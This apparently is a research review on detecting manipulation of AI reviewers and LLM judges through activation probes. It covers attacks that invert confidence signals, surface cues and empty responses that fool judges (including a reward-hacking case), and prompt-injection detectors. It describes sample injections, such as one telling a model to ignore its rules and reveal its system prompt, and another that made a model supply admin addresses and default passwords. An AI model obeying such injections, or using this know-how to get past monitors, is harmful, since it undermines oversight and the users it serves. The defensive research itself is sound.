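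Qwen's probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 sets used for the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B's did in 23% of them. The researchers then trained a probe to predict which sets would be affected. Such a prediction is close to what Wang and colleagues' manuscript alarm requires, which is a sign that confidence depends on something it should not. The probe's AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. With so few sets, the difference could be due to chance. At a false positive rate of 10%, the simpler classifier detected 36% of the affected sets and the probe detected 29%.

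Mishra and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare, on the same examples, a probe with the simplest output signal that might do the same job. For their own probe, they labelled only falls in confidence, although an author who wants a good review is more likely to cause a rise. When they tested the probe on areas of physics absent from its training data, they could not distinguish its result from one obtained with shuffled labels.

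A few experiments did find increases in stated confidence. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports in an exploratory analysis that average stated confidence rose from 45.5 to 69.2 out of 100 when AI agents with limited means of checking facts first saw a wrong anchor, a piece of information that pulls later judgments towards it. Their accuracy barely changed, from 32.5% to 34.0%. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a model stated more confidence, on average, in the same piece of reasoning when additional context surrounded it.

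Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, set out to lower the confidence that models state. They made small changes to medical, legal and general questions, trying to preserve their meaning, and also tested added phrases that worked across many questions. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%. In one test that swapped words for synonyms, confidence fell on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions, and 22% of the originally correct answers changed. Common defences mostly failed or made things worse. The experiments show that stated confidence is easy to disturb, but not how easily an author could raise it.

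Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, including a classifier on activations. Typing errors and earlier conversation did little harm to most methods, but an instruction urging the model to be confident made many of them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods that compare repeated answers held up better than the rest. But AI reviewers' ratings agreed more after manuscripts were rewritten, so comparing repeated runs may be less reliable against a strategic manuscript than against a blunt instruction.

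The same study also tested alarm thresholds, which the researchers chose on one set of questions to catch a given share of wrong answers. They then measured how far the share caught on trivia questions differed from that target. For the activation classifier on Llama-3-8B, the average difference was 5 percentage points when the thresholds were also chosen on trivia questions and 14 when they were chosen on mathematics questions. For another method based on activations, the difference grew from 4 to 30 points.

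### Turning the confidence signal upside down

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) present the most severe attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They studied four models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker slightly alters the picture to change the model's confidence without changing its answer, lowering confidence when the answer is right and raising it when the answer is wrong.

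Before the attack, the typical confidence signal separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model and test set. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.09 or lower in every case, so wrong answers almost always ranked as more trustworthy than right ones. Activation probes and token probabilities both failed. An attacker who did not know which answers were right could still push the AUROC below 0.5 for the two signals the team tested this way.

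Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained probes to withstand the attack. On one model and test set, the least protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on normal pictures and 0.061 under attack. The most resistant version reached 0.385 under attack, still worse than guessing, and fell to 0.629 on normal pictures. Having a separate model check the answers worked better when the attacker had no access to that model, but even then the average AUROC was only 0.57.

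This attack is much harder than rewriting an abstract. It requires full access to the model's weights and a separate search for each picture, and the altered pictures do not work well against other models. The attacker can also change an image almost continuously, whereas an author must choose among readable words. Longer answers gave some protection, with the probes staying modestly above chance on two of the four models when answers ran to roughly 25 to 100 tokens. A review is longer still, so the probes' near-total failure on short answers probably exaggerates the danger to an AI reviewer. The attack still shows that a model can give the same answer with very different internal confidence, and that a probe that works well on ordinary inputs can fail completely on inputs chosen to defeat it.

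### From calibration to detection

Calibration is an average over the tested inputs. Suppose a probe assigns a confidence of 0.9 to an AI reviewer's verdicts on 1,000 honest papers, and 900 of those verdicts are right. If the reviewer also wrongly accepts 50 manipulated papers, and the probe assigns 0.9 to those verdicts too, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The probe still looks reasonably well calibrated, even though it gave high confidence to the wrong verdict on every manipulated paper.

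Strategic manuscripts also produce a biased sample of the reviewer's mistakes. An author who generates 20 abstracts and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting for errors in their favour. If the features that raise the score also raise the probe's reading, this selection will push both up, even if the author doesn't know about the probe. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes may have seen few of this kind. Radharapu and colleagues did not test their probe on answers rewritten to win over the judge, so their results don't show how well it would work on them.

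Predicting errors is different from detecting manipulation. An AI reviewer may be unsure about an honest paper because the topic is new, and an alarm triggered by low confidence would flag it. The reviewer may also correctly accept a paper that exaggerates its claims but deserved acceptance anyway. Even a perfect error probe would not flag that paper, although its author had tried to cheat.

If a probe were trained on human reviewers' decisions because the correct verdicts were unknown, it would also learn the reviewers' mistakes. A direct test of the probe would use pairs of original and rewritten papers that human experts had scored blind. The informative pairs are those where the rewrite raises the AI judge's score but not the experts' score. On these pairs, a useful probe's confidence should be lower for the rewritten version. Researchers could compare the probe with the judge's output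 confidence on the same pairs to see whether reading the activations improves detection. If the probe's confidence did not fall, they could still use the pairs as labelled examples to train a new probe to detect manipulation directly.

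## How surface cues move an AI judge's activations

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused scoring errors by adding surface cues to answers. They recorded AI judges' activations on the original and altered versions and tested whether they could detect the change from the activations. This is probably the closest test so far of the idea behind the manuscript alarm, although it used short answers rather than papers.

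### Seven cues, flattering and damaging

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine test collections, on subjects ranging from school arithmetic to biomedical research. Six language models wrote the 4,500 answers. The researchers then made 14 altered versions of each answer. Each version kept the facts and reasoning but changed one surface feature to make the answer look better or worse. The judge rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10 and output only the number.

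One question asks where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. All 14 versions of the response give the same answer, a forest. One adds a note that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response highly, and another attributes the response to "a known extremist". The table shows the average effect of each cue on the scores given by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that scored the unaltered answers 5.84 on average.

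| Cue | Flattering version | Change | Damaging version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Claims careful revision | +0.77 | Claims to be raw, unchecked AI output | −0.57 |
| Tone | Adds scholarly terms | +0.17 | Adds emotional language | −0.07 |
| Length | Adds a few explanatory phrases | +0.16 | Shortens the text | −0.60 |
| Citations | Adds a plausible citation | +0.02 | Adds "citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
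| Source | Names GPT-4 as the source | +0.01 | Names GPT-2 as the source | −0.38 |
| Author's identity | Names a group meant to be seen favourably | −0.19 | Names a group meant to be seen unfavourably | −0.94 |
| Popularity | Reports that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Reports that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |

Of the flattering cues, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores. Telling the judge that other reviewers liked an answer lowered its score by almost half a point. Damaging cues lowered all seven judges' average scores, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Scores had room to rise, because a strict prompt kept the judges' averages for unaltered answers between 5.3 and 5.7.

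The effects also depended on the subject. "Citation needed" markers took 1.25 points off answers to biomedical research questions but only 0.41 points off answers in school arithmetic. Scientific papers are presumably closer to the biomedical questions.

Xu and colleagues call these effects bias because human raters did not show them. Graduate students compared 250 pairs for each of six cues and rated the altered answers almost exactly equal to the originals. But the students saw both versions and could usually tell that the answer itself was the same. A judge that sees only one version cannot compare them, and a note that most reviewers disliked an answer is some evidence against it, so part of the drop may be reasonable caution. Telling bias from caution matters even more for papers, where an uncited claim can be a real defect.

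### The baseline region and the bias direction

For every answer, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the judge's score. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers there at each of its 32 layers. Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B gave similar results. The researchers left the commercial judges out of this analysis because outsiders cannot access their activations.

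The unaltered answers occupy a region that Xu and colleagues call the baseline manifold. In their two-dimensional map of layer 25, which places similar activations close together, these answers formed a tight cluster. Most answers with one of four cues lay far from it, whether the cue was flattering or damaging. Neither the score nor the subject of the question explained the grouping.

A simpler projection, onto the directions in which the activations vary most, gave less clear results. The paper's appendix describes the same tight cluster, but the main text reports that altered and unaltered answers intermingle. If the main text is right, most of the variation comes from what the answers are about, and a cue adds a smaller shift in some other direction. Damaging cues also changed the overall size of the activations by less than 2% before the final layer, so a monitor that checked only for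 unusually large activations would miss them.

To find the direction of the shift, Xu and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the altered answer's score had moved by at least two points the expected way. They then subtracted the original's activations from those of the altered version:

$$\Delta h = h(\text{altered}) - h(\text{original})$$

The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is one estimate of the bias direction $v$. Suppose a model had only two activations, and three pairs differed by (3, 4), (2, 5) and (4, 3). The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. An answer's projection measures how far its activations lie along this direction. An original answer with activations (2, 6) has a projection of $0.6\times 2+0.8\times 6=6$, and its altered version, with activations (5, 10), has a projection of 11.

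The team tried six ways of estimating the direction. Three summarise the differences, as the average does. The other three draw a boundary between the unaltered answers and a "biased core", and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The core contains answers that the judge marked down by at least two points and that lie farther from the baseline, by Mahalanobis distance, than 90% of unaltered answers. Choosing distant answers makes the two groups easier to separate, so a clean boundary between them is weak evidence that cues in general leave a clear trace.

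The directions estimated from differences nearly coincide with each other, as do those estimated from a boundary, but the two groups are about 50 to 57 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the groups are clearly related, but the paper overstates their agreement when it describes them as converging on a common axis. Using a single direction is also a simplification. For each of the five cues examined, the best direction captures 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, and the best five directions together capture 83% to 89%.

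### Steering the judge along the direction

A direction can accompany low scores without influencing them. To test its influence, Xu and colleagues added it to the activations at one layer while the judge processed an unaltered answer, and let the later layers run as usual:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They measured the effect as the average number of points scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The unpopularity direction shifted Llama's scores by 3.43 points, compared with 1.66 for the written note. A random direction of the same length shifted them by 0.31.

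Across the six cues tested this way, the bias direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of an average random direction, so the abstract's "order of magnitude" fits only the strongest cues. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because among thousands of dimensions they will rarely point towards anything that affects the score. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a cue's direction with that of a different cue. The substituted directions shifted scores by 0.51 to 1.38 points, less than half as much as the matching ones but several times as much as random ones. Each cue seems to change the activations partly in its own way and partly in a way it shares with other cues.

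Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, removing 52% to 62% of the shift that three damaging cues had caused. On answers that had not been used to estimate the direction, it removed 45% to 54%. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used a similar method on self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to favour its own writing, and moved a biased judge towards an unbiased average.

An alarm that only observes activations could not steer them, but steering helps establish what a projection measures. When Roy and colleagues shifted activations along their error probe's direction, no wrong answer became right. By contrast, steering along the bias direction does change the score, so that direction is less likely to reflect something incidental, like the names that Johnston and colleagues' detectors picked up. Strong steering made the judge harsher and also changed how it ranked the answers.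 At the strength that produced the 3.43-point shift, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.58.

### Detecting a cue and predicting its effect

Xu and colleagues trained detectors for two tasks. Cue detection means distinguishing altered answers from unaltered ones. Outcome prediction means identifying which answers the judge will score at least one point lower than their unaltered versions. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 6, and still gives it a 6 after someone adds a note calling it raw AI output. A cue detector should flag the altered answer, but an outcome predictor should not, because the note didn't change the score. If the score falls to 4, both should flag it.

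Cue detection reached an AUROC of 0.972 on a test set that included questions from three collections absent from training. This result covers only damaging cues. Much of the task is also easy without activations, because five of the seven damaging cues insert a fixed marker, such as "GPT-2:" at the start or a note in square brackets at the end. A text search that found all of those markers and ranked everything else at random would have an AUROC of 0.86. It would rank five-sevenths of the altered answers above every original, and the remaining altered answers would rank higher in half of their comparisons.

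The activations did better than that, so they must also have separated the shortened and emotional answers from the originals, with an average AUROC of at least 0.90 across the two cues. A text classifier trained on examples might also separate them (the emotional version of the forest answer calls the moss "wretched"), but Xu and colleagues did not try one.

Outcome prediction was harder. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

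| Detector | Full test set | Collections used in training | Unseen collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, projections only | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Larger model, all features | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.711 | – | – |
| Prompted text detector | 0.633 | 0.638 | 0.624 |

The linear model uses only each answer's projections onto the bias directions at different layers. The larger model, which combines many decision trees, also uses Mahalanobis distances and general summaries of the activations. It did best on collections it had seen in training, but much of that advantage came from patterns specific to those collections. With five other choices of unseen collections, the linear model scored between 0.80 and 0.83 and the larger one between 0.73 and 0.76. These tests used new questions but the same seven cues as in training, so they provide little evidence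 of how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar manipulation.

The detector may predict outcomes partly by recognising which cue is present. Notes about unpopularity lowered scores by 1.56 points on average and emotional language by only 0.07, so knowing the cue could be enough to predict outcomes fairly well. The paper doesn't report separate results for each cue, which would show whether the detector can do more. Campos and colleagues' probe for program code had a similar weakness.

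The researchers also did not test how well the printed score alone predicts the outcome, or how much the activations add, as a fair comparison would. They recorded the activations just before the judge produced its score, when the model had already computed most of what determines it. An answer that gets a 3 is more likely to have lost points to a damaging cue than one that gets a 7.

### How well the anomaly detector did

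Mahalanobis distance is the closest to pure anomaly detection of the study's methods, but the researchers still used labels to train a model that turns the distance into a prediction, which reached an AUROC of 0.711. They don't report an AUROC for distance alone on the easier task of detecting cues.

Another result looks more encouraging. At layer 25, 81% of the examined answers with damaging cues lay farther from the baseline than 90% of unaltered answers did. An alarm set at that distance would catch 81% of these altered answers, with a false positive rate of 10%.

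That rate may not hold for new answers. Computing the distance requires an estimate of how 4,096 activations vary together, and the study had at most 4,500 unaltered answers to estimate it from. With so few examples for so many dimensions, the estimate can fit those answers too closely, and new answers then tend to land farther out even if they are unaltered. Xu and colleagues do not report how many new, unaltered answers crossed the same threshold. A conference would face the same problem unless it had a very large set of trusted papers or used a simpler estimate of the variation.

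The comparison with text also favours the activation detectors. The text detector was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which the researchers asked whether a judge was likely to give the answer a degraded score. It had no training examples and no information about how this particular judge behaved, whereas the activation detectors learned from thousands of labelled cases. Part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.85 therefore comes from training rather than from the use of activations.

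### Authors want higher scores

The outcome predictor learned from cues that lower scores, so it flags answers that the judge has treated too harshly. A strategic author wants the judge to be too generous. At a conference, the predictor might help honest authors whose presentation had lowered their scores, but it could miss authors whose presentation had raised them.

The alarm might even rank papers in the wrong order. In the two-activation example, the original had a projection of 6 and the damaged version 11, so the alarm would treat high values as suspicious. If a flattering cue moved the activations the other way, to a projection of 3, the manipulated answer would look safer than the honest one. If the cue moved them in an unrelated direction, the projection would stay near 6 and the alarm would not detect it.

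Xu and colleagues' results suggest that flattering cues can leave a trace in the judge's activations. Steering along the direction for claims of careful revision raised scores by 0.85 points. In the deeper layers, the shifts caused by those claims also became increasingly distinct from those caused by labelling the author an extremist. But the team did not report a detector trained on flattering cues.

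Most of the flattering cues had little effect, but the problem still matters for papers because rewriting them raised AI reviewers' scores by about a point in several experiments.

AI judges can also approve text that has no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a correct reference answer and one of ten empty responses, such as a punctuation mark. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted a single colon as correct 77% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted the words "Thought process:" 29% of the time. On the same questions, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted each empty response at most about 4% of the time.

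Zhao and colleagues discovered this by accident while training a model with rewards from an AI judge. The model stopped answering questions and wrote only openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. An author who keeps revising a paper in response to an AI reviewer's scores is running a similar search, and may find cues that researchers would not think to test. A hand-picked list of seven cues therefore probably understates what authors can do. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by retraining judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. They did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether a passive monitor would have caught the empty responses.

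### From short answers to papers

Xu and colleagues' data contain no honestly improved answers. The researchers added a cue to every altered answer, and every unaltered answer is a model's first attempt. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising signs of editing, regardless of their purpose. A journal would need a detector that can distinguish a strategic rewrite from an honest author's final polish, which requires examples of both.

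The distance between a cue and the point where the researchers read the activations also matters. Several of the damaging cues are notes at the end of a short answer, followed only by the judge's brief formatting instructions. In a rewritten paper, the changes may be spread over thousands of tokens, and an AI reviewer may write a long review before it gives a score. Any trace of the changes could be much weaker by then, or easier to find elsewhere in the text.

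The changes in a manipulated paper may also contain nothing as recognisable as a bracketed note. The original review of the paper whose score Yang and colleagues raised from 3 to 6 complained that it lacked an analysis of computational complexity. The rewrite admitted some decoy limitations, much as honest authors admit real ones, and the complaint disappeared.

Xu and colleagues say the judge read both the question and the answer, but the prompt templates they print have a place only for the answer. If the prompts left out the question, the judge would have had less evidence of quality than an AI reviewer has and might have relied more on surface cues.

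A detector built for one reviewer model would probably not work unchanged on another. After Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of their three open judges in a common space, the directions for the same cue had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.62, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A conference that changed its AI reviewer would have to estimate the directions again.

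### The search for activation studies on manuscripts

Searches of the preprint site arXiv found no study that recorded an AI reviewer's activations on manipulated and clean versions of whole manuscripts, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Several published experiments include some elements of such a study.

In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had two Gemma 2 models write a three-sentence summary of each paper in a collection of ordinary computer science papers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the models' activations down into features that each ideally stand for one recognisable concept. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether a paper was in the top or bottom quarter for citations, and whether its journal was in the top or bottom quarter on two measures of prestige. Its accuracy ranged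 from 65% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The features that helped predict citations included signs of a literature review and the names of popular technologies such as big data and cloud computing. An author could add fashionable terms without improving the science. An internal signal that correlates with success may therefore increase with the same surface features a manipulator would use. The study included no deliberately manipulated papers, so it does not show how the features would respond to them.

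McCoubrey and colleagues also included the kind of baseline that Xu and colleagues left out, a text classifier trained on the same labels. It scored higher than the internal features on both measures of journal prestige (81% to 75% and 83% to 73%, averaged over three versions of the features) and slightly lower on citations (65% to 68%). Activations contain useful information about papers, but a classifier trained on the text may extract as much or more.

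*Activations as Features* (2025) studies a related task, scoring student essays. It uses linear probes to test whether a model's activations encode writing quality in a way that carries over from one essay question to another. A strategic rewrite may well improve the writing, though, so such a probe would not necessarily flag it.

*AttnTrace* (2025) is closer to the problem of manipulated papers because it includes a case study that traces an instruction hidden in a scientific paper. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The method splits a long input into short passages and ranks them by how strongly the model's output attends to them. Several malicious passages can divide the attention among themselves, which lowers each one's score, so the method repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets of the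 input and combines the results.

In larger tests on texts averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, the method found 78% to 85% of the passages containing injected instructions, and 96% to 99% of the passages it picked out contained them. An open model can do the tracing even when a commercial model wrote the output. The method starts with an output that someone already suspects and returns the five most influential passages. It would also return five for an honest paper, perhaps just the abstract and the main results, so it cannot serve as an alarm on its own.

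Other studies use manuscripts but do not measure activations. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted text after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers and measured how several AI reviewing systems' scores changed. One system's scores changed little, possibly because a second model, which combined the reviews, never received the inserted instruction. A monitor for such a system would have to read the activations of the models that process the manuscript, since the final model may receive only their reviews.

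The rewritten papers from Li and colleagues' study of rhetoric would suit an activation study best. The same language models wrote the strengthened and weakened versions, so a detector could not separate the two sets just by recognising AI editing. The published results contain only review scores, but someone with an open reviewer model could run the manuscripts through it and record the activations to see whether rhetoric leaves a trace in them. Humans rated only the original papers, so establishing which of the higher scores were undeserved would need new human reviews.

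## Five internal detectors of injected instructions, compared

Researchers have built most internal detectors of injected instructions for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. An agent summarising a web page may find a command in the page's text, much as an AI reviewer may find one in a manuscript.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), both of the security company Operant AI, tested five detection methods on the same attacks. They also recorded whether the model followed each injected instruction, and some methods were much better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones.

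### Two probes at the end of the prompt

A web page or a report mostly contains information, while an injected command is an instruction. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions should represent the two differently. Their detector, PIShield, gives the outside text to a model and reads the last token's activations at one layer, $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_n$. It is a logistic regression, a linear probe whose output is a probability:

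$$p(\text{injected}\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_n+b\right)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in SafeReview's training formula.

Zou and colleagues trained PIShield's probes, one per layer, on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with an inserted instruction. They kept the layer whose probe was most accurate on held-out examples. On their test collections, PIShield flagged an average of 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. It failed at every layer of a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

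*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a linear probe, but this one reads the model's state just before the reply begins, after the model has processed both the user's task and the outside text. The probe learns to predict exposure, meaning that the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, whether or not the model follows it.

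Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same test results to pick the best layer for each model.

### How much attention the user's instruction keeps

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each with its own set of the attention weights that *AttnTrace* also uses. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at the weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ that the prompt's last token gives to each token $i$. Adding up the weights on the user's instruction $I$ gives the attention it receives from head $h$ in layer $l$:

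$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}$$

In some heads, an injected command draws attention away from the user's instruction. To find these heads, Hung and colleagues took 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a crude command added. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction was clearly lower for the attacked copies:

$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

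Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $k=4$. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on normal texts, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two sides are 0.48 and 0.40, so the head qualifies. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B did. The detector then averages over the chosen heads $H$ to get a focus score, and a low score is suspicious:

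$$FS=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

This separated attacked from clean inputs with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on five models and two test collections. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the published formula differs from the software. The software divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the outside text. If an attention head puts 0.2 of its attention on the instruction, 0.6 on the outside text and the rest on formatting, the formula returns 0.2 and the software returns 0.25. Gupta and Tembey used the software's version and subtracted it from 1, so that higher values are more suspicious.

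### Roles and unspoken concepts

Chat models use special markers to separate the operator's system instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools and the model's own reasoning. A command in a web page should carry little authority because its marker identifies it as tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models represent such a command as tool output.

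They put the same web texts inside the markers for each role and trained a probe to predict the role from a single token's activations. Since the texts were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The probability it gives to the user role is a token's "Userness":

$$\text{Userness}(t)=P(\text{user}\mid \mathbf{h}_t)$$

When Ye and colleagues marked real users' messages as tool output, the messages still had an average Userness of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. How a text sounded affected its internal role far more than its marker did. Gupta and Tembey adapted the method by measuring how strongly the model represented outside text as system instructions.

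The fifth method, the Jacobian lens or J-Lens, comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to show which words a model's activations make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

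$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Suppose a model had a single activation, and raising it by 0.1 raised the final value by 0.2 in one context and by 0.4 in another. The rates are 2 and 4, which average 3. In a real model, $J_\ell$ is a large table of such averages. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

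In one example, the J-Lens list showed that a Claude model had internally flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection. The basic method works only for concepts that fit in one token, so Gupta and Tembey looked for words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". They trained a classifier on the results, which included readings from the first 20 tokens of the model's response, so their version of J-Lens works partly after the model has started to write.

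### The same attacks for all five

Gupta and Tembey used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs. Every prompt began with a trusted task, followed by labelled external content.

In one failed attack, meeting notes ended with an order to ignore all rules and reveal the hidden system prompt. Qwen refused and offered a summary of the meeting. In a successful attack, a support ticket about travel expenses included an "internal note" with a request for administrator web addresses instead of a normal summary. Qwen supplied plausible addresses and likely default passwords.

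Another language model judged twice whether each response followed the injected instruction, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. Qwen followed 800 of its 2,000 attacks, and Gemma followed 569. No detector was trained on these outcomes. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the benign inputs.

| Detector | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks |
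|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| J-Lens | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Dong probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |
| Role Confusion | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |

Gupta and Tembey report nearly equal overall AUROCs on Qwen for PIShield (0.793) and Attention Tracker (0.794), but the two detectors tended to catch different attacks. PIShield mostly found attacks that Qwen ignored, while Attention Tracker mostly found attacks that Qwen followed.

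On both models, PIShield and J-Lens did better on failed attacks, and the other three did better on successful ones. Some of the differences are small, such as 0.046 for Role Confusion on Gemma and 0.061 for the Dong probe on Qwen, both with a margin of error of about 0.025. Attention Tracker's difference is about 0.25 on both models.

### Noticing an instruction and following it

Gupta and Tembey conclude that noticing an injected instruction and being influenced by it are separate events in a model. A blatant command is easy to notice, but it may also be easy to refuse. PIShield and J-Lens learned to recognise injected text or attack-related concepts, so they respond strongly to such commands. To follow an instruction, a model has to use it when composing the reply, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that use.

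The most direct support comes from *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained separate probes to detect an injection and to predict whether it would succeed. Both probes use how each attention head divides its attention between the instruction and the outside text. The first detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, but its score was a poor guide to which attacks would succeed (0.707). The second, trained on the outcomes of attacks, predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.953.

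The probes also used largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, while predicting its success typically took 100 to 300. The perfect detection score is weak evidence of how well the method would detect harder attacks, because the test used simple templates that Attention Tracker also detected perfectly.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the prompt around it. In one of Qin and colleagues' tasks, sentiment classification, 322 of 500 attacks failed against Qwen3-8B when the prompt contained only a basic instruction, and all 500 failed when the prompt repeated the task after the outside text. A detector trained to recognize the presence of an attack should still flag those 500 inputs, even though the attacks had no effect.

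Dong and colleagues found the opposite problem, where a model follows an attack even though its activations contain evidence of it. They examined 634 turns in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. According to Gupta and Tembey, the model's written reasoning identified the risk in 47.0% of these turns, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

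Dong and colleagues then built a defence that starts the model's reasoning with a short warning against injected instructions whenever the probe flags an injection. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9% without reducing the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The result shows that a probe can find a usable signal that the model would otherwise not have acted on, although the defence goes beyond passive monitoring because it changes the model's reasoning.

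### Other explanations for the split

The successful and failed attacks in Gupta and Tembey's test were different texts. An "internal note" in a support ticket reads more like ordinary business writing than an order to ignore all rules. PIShield may score such attacks lower because they resemble benign text, regardless of what the model does with them. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source and type of attack could explain part of the pattern.

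Some successful attacks also contain an added sentence that no failed attack has. To get more successes, the researchers took attacks that had failed, added a sentence presenting the injected instruction as the controlling request, and kept only the versions that then worked. These versions make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks (41%) but only 53 of Qwen's 800 (7%). A detector that reacted to the added sentence would appear to be good at detecting success, especially on Gemma. This might help explain why the Dong probe's advantage on successful attacks rises from 0.061 on Qwen to 0.239 on Gemma. It is a less likely explanation for Attention Tracker, whose advantage is almost the same on both models.

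Ye and colleagues controlled the wording better. They used one fixed command, to upload a secret file, and varied only the text introducing it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The command's own wording therefore cannot explain the difference, but the introductions could have affected success in ways other than by changing Userness. A stricter test would run the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which the model followed the instruction with those in which it did not. The detectors that read only the prompt would give every run the same score, so they could at best predict how often the attack succeeds.

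Adapting the methods to a common format may also have changed the results. PIShield normally reads only the outside text, but here it read the whole prompt, which always contained a legitimate instruction. It was also trained on 680 pairs of examples per model, compared with 20,000 examples in the original work. Gupta and Tembey trained the Dong probe on records of agents using tools and applied it to single prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which original method is best. It also covers only one prompt layout and two models of similar size.

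### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

None of these experiments used papers under review, so we can only infer how the detectors would work on manuscripts. Hidden instructions fit the detectors well because the request for a review is the user's task, the manuscript is the outside text, and the hidden sentence is an instruction that does not belong there. Role probes may be especially relevant to the most effective hidden prompts that Collu and colleagues tested, because those prompts imitated part of the reviewer's request.

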